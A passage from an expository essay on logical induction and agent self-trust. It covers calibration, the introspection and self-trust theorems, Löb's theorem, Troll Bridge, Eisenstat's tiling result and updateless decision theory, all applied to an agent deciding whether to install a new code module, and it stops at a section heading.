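Logical induction gets such frequencies right and also respects logical relationships. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) had dealt with the logical relationships. For example, if exactly one of three sentences is true, the sum of their probabilities should approach 1. However, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reported that its researchers could achieve each property separately but had difficulty achieving both at once.

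The result about frequencies applies to lists of sentences whose truth looks random. A list of sentences, each of which PA can prove or refute, is *pseudorandom* with frequency p if it passes the following test. For every efficient rule that selects infinitely many sentences from the list, possibly using the prices so far, the proportion of true sentences among those selected approaches p. No efficient rule can then find a part of the list where true sentences are more or less common than elsewhere. If the list is also efficiently computable, the price of its nth sentence on day n approaches p.

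Suppose p is 0.10 but the price keeps falling below 0.08. A trader can buy a share whenever this happens and its previous share has been settled. Its purchases follow a selection rule, so in the long run about one in ten of its shares pays 1. Each share costs less than 0.08, so the trader gains at least 0.02 per share on average. These gains eventually outweigh its losing streaks, so it exploits the prices. If the price kept rising above 0.12, another trader could profit by selling.

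A program can calculate the nth digit of pi in time polynomial in n, so a trader could know the digit by day n, and the price would have to approach 0 or 1 instead of 0.10. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use much later digits in their formal example. Their nth sentence is about the digit at position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function. For n = 3 the position is only 61, but for n = 4 it has far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. If no efficient rule can predict these digits, which seems likely but which nobody has proved, the prices approach 0.10.

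Now suppose B exceeds 100 on 2% of readings, and nobody can efficiently predict which ones. The price of "B(n) ≤ 100" on day n then approaches 0.98. If the failure rate is 11% on multiples of ten and 1% on other readings, the overall rate is still 2%, but a selection rule can separate the two groups. The prices then approach 0.89 for multiples of ten and 0.99 for other readings. (If B were fast enough for a trader to run it on reading n by day n, the prices would approach 0 or 1, as they do for the early digits of pi.)

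Rare failures are more worrying. Suppose B fails on only one reading between 1,000 and 2,000, one between 2,000 and 4,000, one between 4,000 and 8,000, and so on. Suppose also that the positions of these readings are unpredictable. The proportion of safe readings approaches 1 under any efficient selection rule, so the prices approach 1 too. But B still fails infinitely often, and on the day of each failure the agent may be almost certain that B is safe. An agent that must never get a reading above 100 therefore needs more than a high price for each reading.

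### When a price of 80% means 80%

The prices also satisfy a form of calibration. In an efficiently computable list of sentences that PA can prove or disprove, with the nth sentence priced on day n, some may have prices of about 0.80. If infinitely many do, and the proportion of those that are true converges, it converges to about 80%.

The condition that the proportion converges matters. Suppose B handles readings in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and uses one table entry for each block. If the entry is correct, every setting in the block is safe; if not, every setting is too high. Half of the entries are correct, with no predictable pattern. The right probability for each claim is therefore 50%, and Garrabrant and colleagues show that the prices approach it. But by the end of a block, that block contains about 90% of all the readings so far. More than 90% of the claims priced at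 about 50% have then turned out true if the block was safe, and fewer than 10% if it was unsafe. The prices look badly calibrated on most days, although no efficient reasoner could have done better.

In such cases the theorem only guarantees that the prices look well calibrated infinitely often. A stronger guarantee applies if the agent looks only at widely spaced claims, so that there is time to find out whether one is true before pricing the next. The average difference between the prices and the truth then approaches zero.

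Calibration is also a fairly weak requirement, because a reasoner whose "80%" claims come true too rarely can compensate by giving 80% to some claims it knows are true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove more generally that no efficient selection rule can pick out sentences whose prices are consistently too high or too low, provided that the frequency of truth among the selected sentences converges.

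### One reading and every reading

An agent that wants to install B permanently cares about the claim "for every x, B(x) ≤ 100". Provability induction also applies to a list of such claims. Suppose a code generator produces a new module every day, and PA proves that each module keeps the bound on all readings. The price on day n of the general claim about the nth module then approaches 1, even if the proofs keep getting longer. If every module breaks the bound somewhere, the prices approach 0, even if the bad readings are too large to find by testing.

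The difficult case is a module that keeps the bound even though PA cannot prove the general claim. The limiting price of this claim is then strictly below 1, a property called *non-dogmatism*. Garrabrant and colleagues also show roughly how far below 1 it must be. Let k be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given sentence. There is a fixed positive constant C such that if PA cannot prove the sentence, its limiting price is at most 1 − C·2⁻ᵏ, and if PA cannot refute the sentence, its limiting price is at least C·2⁻ᵏ. The guaranteed gap below 1 is therefore larger for a simple unprovable claim than for a complicated one, although C could be tiny.

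The price of each instance still approaches 1. For any computable function f, the price on day n of "for every x up to f(n), B(x) ≤ 100" also approaches 1, because each of these claims has a proof. If f(n) = 10ⁿ, then on every sufficiently late day n the agent is almost certain that B is safe on the first 10ⁿ readings, while its price for the claim about all readings might settle at 0.70.

It is consistent to be sure of every instance but not of the general claim, because the limiting prices also give weight to models of PA with extra "numbers", like those in the procrastination paradox. In such a model, B can keep the bound on every ordinary reading and break it on one of the extra ones. No theorem of PA rules this out, so the price of the general claim has to stay below 1.

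A real machine will never receive one of these extra readings, and it will receive only finitely many ordinary ones. A high price for a large enough finite range could therefore be enough for the agent, if it knew the price was already reliable.

### Consistency

The consistency of PA is a claim of the same kind. Suppose B returns 140 if its input encodes a derivation of "0 = 1" in PA, and returns 0 otherwise. B keeps the bound on all inputs exactly when PA is consistent. If PA is consistent, it proves for each input separately that B keeps the bound, but it cannot prove that B does so on all inputs.

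Garrabrant and colleagues show that, for any computable function f, the price a logical inductor gives on day n to "PA has no derivation of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. The inductor therefore comes to price such claims highly without checking every string up to that length. But its price for "PA is consistent", which has no limit on length, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

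The result about limited lengths also holds for other consistent theories, including theories stronger than PA. A reasoner that presumed every theory consistent until someone found a contradiction would satisfy it too, but would go on trusting inconsistent theories for a very long time. By contrast, for any efficiently computable list of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor's price on day n for "the nth theory is consistent" approaches 0, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long for anyone to have found.

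The agent can assume that PA is consistent by using conditional prices, dividing the price of "φ and PA is consistent" by the price of "PA is consistent". The result is capped at 1 because early prices can be inconsistent enough to push it higher. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these conditional prices form a logical inductor over PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to this stronger theory too, so the price of the statement that this theory is consistent also stays below 1.

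### The cost of believing every true bound

One might prefer a method whose probability for "for every x, B(x) ≤ 100" approaches 1 whenever the claim is true. Will Sawin and Abram Demski studied such methods in a 2013 report, released by MIRI in 2014. The claim about B is a Π₁ sentence, which states that every number has some property that a program can check. A Π₂ sentence states that for every x there is a y such that the two together have some property that a program can check. For example, "B halts on every reading" is a Π₂ sentence, because it states that for every reading there is a number of steps after which B has stopped.

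Sawin and Demski proved that if a computable method's probabilities converge to 1 on every true Π₁ sentence and satisfy some plausible coherence conditions, the method must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π₂ sentences.

This can happen with a program T, which is much like q. On input x, T calculates the method's probabilities for the days after day x, and halts when it reaches the first day on which the probability of "T halts on every input" is below 0.01.

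1. Suppose T runs forever on some input x. Then on every day after day x, the probability of "T halts on every input" is at least 0.01.
2. That is a true Π₁ sentence, so the method's probability for it approaches 1.
3. The sentence implies that T does not halt on every input. By coherence, the probability of "T halts on every input" must approach 0, which contradicts line 1.
4. So T does halt on every input. The probability of this true claim must therefore fall below 0.01 again and again, and its limit is at most 0.01.

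We could replace 0.01 with one in a million without making the sentence much longer. An agent using such a method would come to trust every controller that keeps its bound, but it would also become almost certain that some reliable programs sometimes fail to return an answer.

A logical inductor escapes at line 2, because its price for a true Π₁ sentence that PA cannot prove stays below 1.

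## What a logical inductor believes about itself

A logical inductor's prices are the output of a program, so the inductor also has to price claims about them, such as "the price of 'B(7) ≤ 100' on day 50 is above 0.70". Such a claim can refer to the prices by containing the inductor's source code, so it doesn't need the new symbol for the reasoner's probabilities that the 2013 reflection principle requires.

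The deductive process can settle such a sentence by working through the inductor's algorithm up to day 50, but this may take far longer than 50 days.

### Today's prices

The *introspection theorem* of Garrabrant and colleagues describes what an inductor believes about its current prices. Take an efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … and two probabilities a and b. For each day n, consider the claim "the price of φₙ on day n is between a and b". Choose a margin δₙ for each day that is positive, efficiently computable and shrinks to zero. The theorem states that there is an error εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day n:

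- If the price of φₙ is between a + δₙ and b − δₙ, the price of the claim is above 1 − εₙ.
- If the price of φₙ is at most a − δₙ or at least b + δₙ, the price of the claim is below εₙ.

Suppose φₙ is "B(n) ≤ 100", a is 0.70 and b is 0.90. If the price of φₙ is 0.80 on some late day, the inductor assigns a probability near 1 to the statement that the price is between 0.70 and 0.90. If the price is 0.95, it assigns that statement a probability near 0. If the price is 0.7001, the theorem gives no guarantee until the margin is below 0.0001.

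The theorem holds because a trader's orders can depend on today's prices, so a trader can use the price of φₙ without running the inductor's algorithm. Suppose the price of φₙ were 0.80 on infinitely many days, but the claim that it is between 0.70 and 0.90 cost only 0.60. A trader could buy a share in the claim on such a day, wait for the deductive process to confirm it, and gain 0.40 each time. The theorem needs the margin because the trader's order must shrink gradually to zero as the price of φₙ approaches 0.70 or 0.90, so the trader cannot correct mistakes right at those bounds.

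The theorem gives no guarantee for any particular sentence and day. The inductor first has to learn how claims about its prices relate to its own code, and it learns this from the whole sequence.

### A sentence about its own price

Self-knowledge usually leads to paradox, and the obvious way to test a logical inductor for this is to use a sentence that refers to its own price. For each day n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence χₙ that PA proves equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below 0.50".

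Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 0.50." If the price is 0.40, χₙ is true, and a trader who buys a share gains 0.60. If the price is 0.60, χₙ is false, and a trader who sells a share gains 0.60. A logical inductor cannot keep making either mistake. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n approaches 0.50 as n grows. If χₙ is defined with any other rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1, the price approaches that threshold instead.

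A trader that could react to the exact price would still make money, since the sentence is true at 0.4999999 and false at 0.50. But traders can only switch gradually from buying to selling, so the algorithm can find a price very close to 0.50 at which their orders almost cancel out.

The inductor therefore does not know whether its price is above or below 0.50. The claim that the price is below 0.50 is equivalent to χₙ, so the inductor gives it a probability of about one half. This is consistent with the introspection theorem because the price is within the margin around 0.50. The inductor also becomes almost certain that the price is between 0.49 and 0.51.

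If a sentence says that its own price will be below 0.80, then efficient traders must see about an 80% chance that the price will end up just below 0.80. They would buy if they could tell that the chance was higher, and sell if they could tell that it was lower. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner, who asks how likely you think it is that at 10am tomorrow you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that you will, you have reason to doubt it, and if you doubt it, you have reason to become more confident. Your belief ends up so close to 80% that you cannot tell what the scanner will report.

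Once day n has passed, whether χₙ is true is an ordinary question about a program's output. Anyone with enough computing power can calculate that day's price precisely enough to see which side of the threshold it was on, and the price of χₙ converges to 0 or 1.

### Later prices

An agent that plans to keep thinking also needs beliefs about its future prices. To state the results about these beliefs, we need to define an expectation. Let X be a number between 0 and 1 that PA uniquely determines, such as the price of some sentence on a later day. On day n, the inductor's expectation of X, written Eₙ(X), is the average of its prices for the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n" and so on, up to "X > (n − 1)/n". If these prices are 1, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30 on day 4, the expectation is 0.70. Multiplying each possible value by its probability and adding up the results is more familiar, but the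 sum could be greater than 1 on an early day, when the inductor might give high prices to several incompatible values.

A *deferral function* f assigns to each day n a later day f(n), and a program must be able to compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n) itself. This requirement is weak enough to allow n + 1, 2n and 2ⁿ. It ensures that a trader has time on day f(n) to work out which earlier sentence to look at. From here on, m stands for f(n), and Pₘ(φₙ) is the price of φₙ on day m.

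Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any efficiently computable sequence of such numbers Xₙ, the difference between

Eₙ(Xₙ) and Eₙ("Eₘ(Xₙ)")

shrinks to zero as n grows. The inductor's expectation today matches what it expects to expect later. For example, let Xₙ be the proportion of readings from 1 to 2ⁿ on which B exceeds 100. If the inductor currently expects this proportion to be 0.02, its expectation of its own later estimate is also about 0.02.

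The same holds for the price of a sentence. The difference between Pₙ(φₙ) and Eₙ("Pₘ(φₙ)") shrinks to zero, so the inductor expects no net change in its prices.

A logical inductor may still assign high probability to a large change in one of its own prices. Suppose the price of "B(n) ≤ 100" is 0.60 today, and that B will have finished its run on n long before day m. The inductor can assign a probability close to 1 to the price being near 0 or 1 by day m, as long as it assigns about 0.60 to the price being near 1.

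To see why the inductor cannot foresee a rise, suppose it expected the later price to be 0.70. A trader could then do the following:

1. Today, buy a share of φₙ for 0.60, and sell for 0.70 a contract that pays whatever Pₘ(φₙ) turns out to be. (The trader can build this contract from shares in the sentences that define the expectation.)
2. On day m, sell the share and buy back the contract. By introspection, both now cost about the same.
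3. Keep the difference of about 0.10, and start again with a new sentence.

Ordinary probability theory has a similar rule for evidence. If a detective knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet is the murderer, she should already believe it today. A logical inductor extends this rule to changes in belief that come from more thinking, without new observations.

However, a reasoner can satisfy the rule without trusting its future beliefs. In their 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that gives φ a probability of 0.50 and expects to find out later whether φ is true. It also expects to react insanely, giving φ probability 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false. Its expected later probability is 0.50, the same as today's, although it is certain that its later belief will be wrong.

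### The self-trust theorem

A reasoner that trusts itself should treat its own later confidence as evidence. If it supposes that it will later give φ a probability above p, it should now give φ a probability of at least about p:

Pr(φ given that the later probability of φ is above p) ≥ p, approximately.

As it stands, this condition is too strong. Let φₙ be equivalent to "the price of φₙ on day m is below 0.50". If we suppose that the price on day m will be 0.50 or more, then φₙ is false by definition, so a good reasoner should now give it a probability close to 0, as an inductor does. Under this supposition, the inductor knows which side of the threshold the later price falls on, and the later inductor lacks that information.

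The solution is to blur the threshold. Instead of asking whether Pₘ(φₙ) is above p, we use a weight W that depends on it continuously:

- W is 0 if Pₘ(φₙ) is at most p.
- W rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as Pₘ(φₙ) goes from p to p + δₙ.
- W is 1 if Pₘ(φₙ) is above p + δₙ.

For example, if p is 0.95 and δₙ is 0.01, a later price of 0.95 has weight 0, a price of 0.955 has weight 0.5, and a price of 0.97 has weight 1. We also write 1(φₙ) for the number that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The *self-trust theorem* then states that

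Eₙ(1(φₙ) · W) ≳ p · Eₙ(W),

where ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right side shrinks to zero as n grows. The theorem holds for every efficiently computable sequence of sentences φₙ and margins δₙ, and for every deferral function. The threshold p may also change from day to day.

Dividing both sides by Eₙ(W) recovers the simpler condition. Suppose the price of "B(n) ≤ 100" is 0.30 today, and the inductor assigns a 20% chance to its price on day m being above 0.95. If we ignore the narrow range in which W is between 0 and 1, Eₙ(W) is 0.20 and the right side is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. On a late enough day, the inductor must therefore assign a probability of about 0.19 or more to B(n) being at most 100 *and* the later price being above 0.95. Dividing by 0.20 gives a probability of about 0.95 or more that B(n) is at most 100, conditional on the later price being above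 0.95, even though today's unconditional price is only 0.30.

The insane reasoner fails this test. It assigns probability 0.50 to later becoming certain of φ, so the right side is 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. But it expects φ to be false whenever that happens, so the left side is 0.

The division only makes sense if Eₙ(W) stays well above zero. If the inductor becomes ever more certain that its later price will not exceed 0.95, both sides of the inequality approach 0, and the theorem places no useful limit on their ratio. We can therefore learn little from it about later beliefs that the inductor now considers extremely unlikely.

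The proof starts on day m, when Pₘ(φₙ) is a known price and traders can calculate W. If W is above 0, the price of φₙ is above p, so the expected value of 1(φₙ) · W is at least about p · W. If W is 0, both sides are 0. The inequality therefore holds on day m, apart from a shrinking error. Garrabrant and colleagues then use another of their theorems, *preemptive learning*, to move the inequality back to day n. By this theorem, if an inductor's prices always come to follow some pattern on later days, they already come to follow it by day n.

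The blurred threshold also gives sensible answers about the paradoxical sentence φₙ. The inductor assigns φₙ a probability close to 0 if we suppose that the sentence's later price will be exactly 0.50, but about one half if we suppose only that the price will be extremely close to 0.50.

### Why Löb's theorem does not rule this out

Self-trust closely resembles the principle □P → P, which a consistent theory can prove only for sentences it proves anyway. The principle goes from "I will prove P" to P, while self-trust goes from "I will be very confident of φ" to being very confident of φ now. Despite the resemblance, self-trust is possible for a logical inductor.

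Löb's theorem is about implications that a theory proves. The self-trust theorem is an inequality between the inductor's probabilities, which Garrabrant and colleagues proved by studying the inductor from outside. It does not give PA a proof of "if Pₘ(φₙ) is above 0.95, then φₙ is true", and it adds no sentences to the deductive process's list, so the premise of Löb's theorem never appears there.

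The inequality is also too loose to support a version of Löb's argument within the prices. That argument fails if any step can lose a little probability, and self-trust permits an error every day. The error shrinks to zero in the long run, but the theorem allows it to be large on any particular day.

Suppose φₙ is "0 = 1" for every n. The left side of the inequality then approaches 0, so the right side must too. The inductor therefore becomes almost certain that on day m it will not give "0 = 1" a price noticeably above 0.95. This resembles a belief in its own consistency but covers only one specified day, and it can be checked in PA by running the inductor's algorithm up to that day. The limiting price of "PA is consistent", a claim about derivations of every length, is still below 1.

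Other kinds of probabilistic reasoner might trust themselves in a similar way. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) discusses heuristic estimators, hypothetical algorithms that estimate a mathematical quantity from arguments that need not be proofs. Such an estimator would trust itself if it raised its estimate on learning that a good argument for a large value exists, before being given the argument. The paper notes that Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent this, but that nobody can properly investigate the question without a clearer idea of how an estimator would work.

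### Letting a later self decide

Van Fraassen's principle requires your probability for P to be a when you suppose that your future probability for P will be a. This is stricter than self-trust because it requires equality instead of a lower bound, applies at every moment instead of in the long run, and lets you suppose an exact value for the future probability. Supposing an exact value causes the contradictions with self-referential sentences. Even in the version that uses a closed interval, the condition changes abruptly between true and false at the interval's endpoints. The self-trust theorem avoids this by using a weight that changes continuously.

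Exact versions of the principle also fail for a more general reason. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) study how to defer to a "modest" expert, one that is not certain what its own probabilities are. If you suppose that the expert has particular probabilities, you are certain that it has them but the expert is not, so you cannot match its opinions on everything. A logical inductor is modest in this sense because it cannot tell whether its price for χₙ is below 0.50.

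It can still make sense to defer to a modest expert. In one example, a and b are the only two possibilities, and you think they are equally likely. The expert assigns probability 0.90 to a if a is true, and 0.80 to b if b is true. Learning that the expert assigns 0.90 to a would make you certain of a, so you would not adopt the expert's probability. But the expert is closer to the truth than you are in both cases, so you should be happy to let it place your bets.

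Dorst and colleagues propose *total trust* as the right form of deference. You totally trust an expert if, for every quantity X and every threshold t, your expectation of X is at least t when you suppose that the expert's expectation of X is at least t. They prove that you totally trust an expert exactly when, whatever options you face, you expect to do at least as well by letting the expert's probabilities determine your choice as by using your own.

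The condition has to cover quantities as well as sentences. In another of their examples, you assign probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27 to three possibilities, and a bet on them pays 29, −3 and −13. You don't know which of three sets of probabilities the expert has, but it would accept the bet with any of them. By your own probabilities, the bet loses 0.26 on average, so you would not want the expert to decide whether to accept it. Yet you satisfy the version of trust that covers only sentences, even when you apply it to conditional probabilities.

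The self-trust theorem covers only sentences, but Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a more general result about quantities. For any weight W between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on prices up to day m, the difference between

Eₙ(Xₙ · W) and Eₙ("Eₘ(Xₙ)" · W)

shrinks to zero. If W is a blurred version of the condition that Eₘ(Xₙ) is above t, the second expression is at least about t · Eₙ(W). The result is total trust in one's later self, with a blurred threshold and a shrinking error.

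The equivalence that Dorst and colleagues prove assumes coherent probabilities over finitely many possibilities, so it does not apply directly to an inductor's prices. But we can check a simple decision by hand. Suppose the agent can handle reading n with module B or with the old, slow controller. Using B is worth 1 if B(n) is at most 100 and 0 otherwise, while using the old controller is always worth 0.95. The price of "B(n) ≤ 100" is 0.30 today, so an agent choosing now would keep the old controller and expect 0.95.

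Now suppose the agent can wait until day m without penalty and use B only if the price is then above 0.95. As before, it thinks there is a 20% chance of this. Those cases contribute at least about 0.19 to its expectation, and the other 80% contribute 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. The total is at least about 0.95, so the agent does not expect to lose by letting its later self decide. If it expects the price to be close to 1 when it uses B, those cases contribute about 0.20, and the total is about 0.96.

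### The same program, running for longer

All of these theorems compare one program's prices on two different days. The later prices deserve trust because they come from the same algorithm, which must still avoid exploitation by the same traders and has processed more proofs. If the agent replaces the inductor with a faster program, the self-trust theorem gives the agent no reason to believe the statements to which the new program assigns high probability.

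Pₘ(φₙ) stands for the output of the inductor's present source code, run up to day m, though it is easy to misread as "the probability I will give φₙ on day m". If the agent has installed different code by then, Pₘ(φₙ) is still the price that the old code would have produced, even if no machine ever calculates it. Such an agent is in a similar position to the person in the objection to van Fraassen who expects to take a drug, because the theorem concerns trust in Pₘ, and the agent's actual beliefs on that day may differ from Pₘ.

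## From trusting one's beliefs to approving a change in one's own code

A logical inductor may trust its later prices, but an agent that uses one still has to choose what to do. Suppose the agent can replace part of its own code with module B. It has to estimate how well things will go if it installs B and if it doesn't, even though it will see only one of these outcomes.

### Actions the agent never takes

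The obvious estimate is a conditional price, which is the price of "I install B and the machine stays safe" divided by the price of "I install B". If the agent is almost sure that it won't install B, both prices are tiny, and a small error in either can change the estimate a lot. For example, prices of 0.001 and 0.002 give an estimate of 0.50, but if the first price were 0.0015, the estimate would be 0.75.

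Trading does little to correct such errors, because nobody can win a bet about what follows from installing B on a day when the agent doesn't install it. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a proof sketch discussed below, notes that the good properties of an inductor's conditional prices hold only for actions whose daily probabilities add up to infinity. An agent that tries an action with probability 1/n on day n meets this condition, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If the probability is 1/2ⁿ, the total is 1, so the agent should expect to try the action only once.

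A false belief can therefore persist because the agent never tests it. Suppose the agent thinks it would install B only if a cosmic ray had corrupted its memory. It then expects installing B to go badly, so it never installs B and never finds out that it was wrong.

Trying things at random helps more with actions the agent can repeat, such as running B on a single reading, than with a permanent change to its own code. Demski and colleagues note that an agent cannot learn how good such a change is, because it will not have seen all the consequences by any finite time.

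Another problem is that a logical inductor does not choose which sentences to reason about, and its guarantees cover lists of sentences that traders can generate quickly. A sentence about the agent's present situation may have to include everything the agent has done so far. Those actions depended on prices that took a very long time to compute, so the traders may be unable to work out which sentence describes the agent's actual situation.

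### Troll Bridge

Löb's theorem can also distort what an agent believes about an action. Abram Demski shows this in *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat.

An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely has a utility of 10, and not crossing has a utility of 0. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, giving a utility of −10.

Let the agent's probabilities give 1 to everything PA proves and 0 to everything PA refutes. The agent follows these rules in order:

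- If its probability for "I cross" is 0, it crosses.
- If its probability for "I don't cross" is 0, it doesn't cross.
- Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and in a tie it doesn't cross.

The first two rules, called the *chicken rule*, stop the agent from ever proving what it will do. Without them, an agent could reject a good action because of a *spurious proof*. If it proved that it won't cross, it would also have proved "if I cross, the result is terrible", because a false premise implies anything. It would then refuse to cross for that reason, which would make the proof correct.

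In this version, crossing for a dumb reason means crossing because of the first rule. A consistent agent never does that, so one would expect it to think the bridge fairly safe and cross. But let K be the claim "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10". PA can follow this argument about the agent's code:

1. Suppose that PA proves K, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of whatever PA proves, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying.
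3. It therefore didn't cross because crossing looked better. It must have crossed because of the first rule.
4. The troll then blows up the bridge, and the agent's utility is −10.
5. So if PA proves K, then K is true.

PA proves line 5, which is □K → K, so by Löb's theorem PA also proves K. The agent is then certain that the bridge will blow up if it crosses, so it does not cross.

We saw earlier that Löb's proof fails when "at least 99% likely" replaces "provable". It works here because the box still stands for provability in PA and the agent is certain of whatever PA proves, so its uncertainty about everything else doesn't block the proof. The size of the loss doesn't matter either. If an explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, the agent would still give up a gain of 10 to avoid it, because it thinks that pursuing the gain would inevitably cause the explosion.

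A commenter argued that this reasoning is sane. On this argument, an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has therefore proved its own consistency, which means it is inconsistent and the bridge will blow up. I think this is a fair defence of an agent that acts only on proofs, and Demski accepts that such an agent cannot be expected to cross. But the argument is weak for an agent that is supposed to weigh risks. Demski compares the mistake to rejecting a chess move because only a madman would play it, and a madman would then play the rest of the game badly. Whether the move is mad depends on its consequences, so the player has to work those out without assuming madness.

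Learning from experience does not obviously help. Demski describes an agent that uses logical induction, faces the bridge repeatedly, and sometimes acts at random. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses at random or if PA is inconsistent. According to Demski, the agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing. He leaves out the proof of this claim, so it has less support than the argument above.

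The troll example tests theories of how an agent should evaluate actions it might not take. The scenario is unrealistic, and such cases are not among Demski's main worries. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he proposes that an agent's beliefs about what would happen if it crossed need not agree with everything it can prove about crossing. The agent could then prove K and still cross, which breaks the argument at line 3. But the proposal puts only a few constraints on such beliefs, so an agent could meet them all and still be badly wrong about what module B would do.

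### A tiling theorem for logical inductors

In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski says he has lost interest in the proof-based approach to tiling because probabilistic results seem strong enough and look less suspicious. He mentions one limited result for logical inductors, from Eisenstat in 2018.

Eisenstat's agent chooses action 0 or action 1 each day. Its utility is a number between 0 and 1, given by a known formula that takes the whole infinite sequence of actions as input. The formula is computable and continuous, so the first actions determine the utility to within a small margin. The traders receive a list of the agent's past actions, which deals with the problem of finding the right sentences. Each day, the agent puts 0 and then 1 into the formula as its next action, compares the inductor's expectations of the utility, and takes the action with the higher expected utility.

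Later actions make less and less difference to the total, so without a correction any two ways of choosing them would eventually look equally good, and the theorem would be trivial. Eisenstat therefore scales up each day's differences to match how much the remaining actions can still change the total.

Suppose the agent is considering whether to let another algorithm, R, make its choices for the next k days. Let V₀ be the utility the agent expects today if it makes every choice itself, and let Vⱼ be the utility it expects today if R makes the next j choices and the agent makes the rest. The theorem is that V₀ is at least Vₖ, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as the days go by.

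The key assumption is that the expected utility of "I take whichever action I choose" approaches the expected utility of the particular action that looks best. This must hold even if R, rather than the agent, chose the last few actions. The gap between the two expected utilities must also close at a rate that traders can calculate.

The proof then goes one day at a time:

1. Today the agent takes the action that looks better. R's action is one of the two options, so V₀ is at least V₁.
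2. Imagine the agent tomorrow, after R has chosen today's action. It would again take the action that looks better, so tomorrow it would expect at least as much from its own choice as from another day of R.
3. A logical inductor's expectation today matches what it expects to expect tomorrow. So V₁ is at least V₂ today.
4. The same argument for later days gives V₂ ≥ V₃, and so on up to Vₖ.

Line 3 relies on the self-trust results from the previous section. The agent has to know that tomorrow's expectations will favour its own choice, but it does not have to know anything else about what it will think tomorrow.

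The theorem is much weaker than it may sound, because the agent has to be able to work out R's actions in advance, in polynomial time and without looking at its own prices. R cannot respond to a complicated environment, because then predicting R would mean simulating that environment. Such an agent can compare itself with a fixed schedule of actions, which falls well short of the Vingean principle.

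The length k also has to stay fixed. If each inequality in the chain may be wrong by 0.001, the errors add up to at most 0.01 over 10 days, but over 1,000 days they could add up to 1, which is the whole range of utilities. For a fixed k, the agent can wait until the errors are small enough. If k grows with time, every day adds new inequalities that the inductor may not have learned yet, and the total error may never become small. The argument therefore doesn't cover a permanent change of code, which needs an unlimited k.

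The formula for utility also causes trouble, because it depends only on the actions and treats them as free choices. This makes the troll harmless, since the agent can go back and calculate what crossing would have earned. But it gives the wrong answer when someone predicts the agent's action and bases the reward on that prediction. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, a predictor leaves a large sum only for agents it expects to turn down a small one. Eisenstat's agent would take the small sum every time and miss the large one.

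An environment can also penalize an agent for being the kind of agent it is. Suppose the environment simulates the agent and rewards only the action the agent does not take. The agent comes to believe that each action has an even chance of being the rewarded one, so it expects 0.50 from either. Yet it expects 0 from "whichever action I choose", so the key assumption fails. In such an environment, the agent has a good reason to become a different kind of agent, and no tiling theorem should imply otherwise.

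*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* tries to avoid several of these obstacles. The agent chooses an action together with the program that will choose the next action, and it evaluates each such pair by supposing that it chooses that pair. The agent looks only one step ahead, so it does not have to judge a long list of future actions.

The sketch again assumes that "whichever action I choose" is worth as much as the best particular action, and that the environment does not penalize the agent for how it chooses. It also assumes that the agent can copy its rivals, which is called strategy stealing. For example, if there is a prize for performing a dance correctly, an agent that half remembers the steps may want to rewrite itself as a program that knows them all. If it can calculate that program's next move, it can make that move without changing its code.

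The remaining assumption is that the agent has a form of trust in its later expectations, given what it will have done by then. A commenter objected that logical inductors do not have this property for all sentences. The proof's proponent replied that the proof only uses it for claims the agent can settle on the same day, but later became less confident even of that. The proof also uses exact equalities, which inductors reach only in the limit, and it fails if the agent sometimes acts at random. Without random actions, however, the conditional prices are unreliable.

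### Updateless decision theory

*Understanding Trust*, by Demski and colleagues, starts from updateless decision theory (UDT) because this theory removes one common reason for wanting to change one's own code. Under UDT, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation.

The standard example is *counterfactual mugging*. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of $45 (half of $100 minus half of $10). After you see heads, paying just costs you $10.

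An agent that acts on its updated beliefs refuses to pay. If it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would turn itself into an agent that pays, so its way of making decisions does not tile. A UDT agent pays anyway and has nothing to gain from the rewrite.

UDT 1.1, one of the two main versions of UDT, makes a single calculation to pick a complete policy, which lists a response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues give a short proof that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its utility depends only on how it behaves. They don't find this very satisfying, because an agent that has already worked out all its future actions doesn't need to trust anyone, and no realistic agent could do the calculation.

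UDT 1.0 handles one observation at a time. When it observes o, it takes the action a with the highest expected utility, given that a is its response to o. It uses its original probabilities and stays uncertain about its other responses, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks you twice to press a red or a green button and wipes your memory in between. You get $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If you think there is an 80% chance that you press red the other time, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green $2, so you press red.

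### Theorem 3 of *Understanding Trust*

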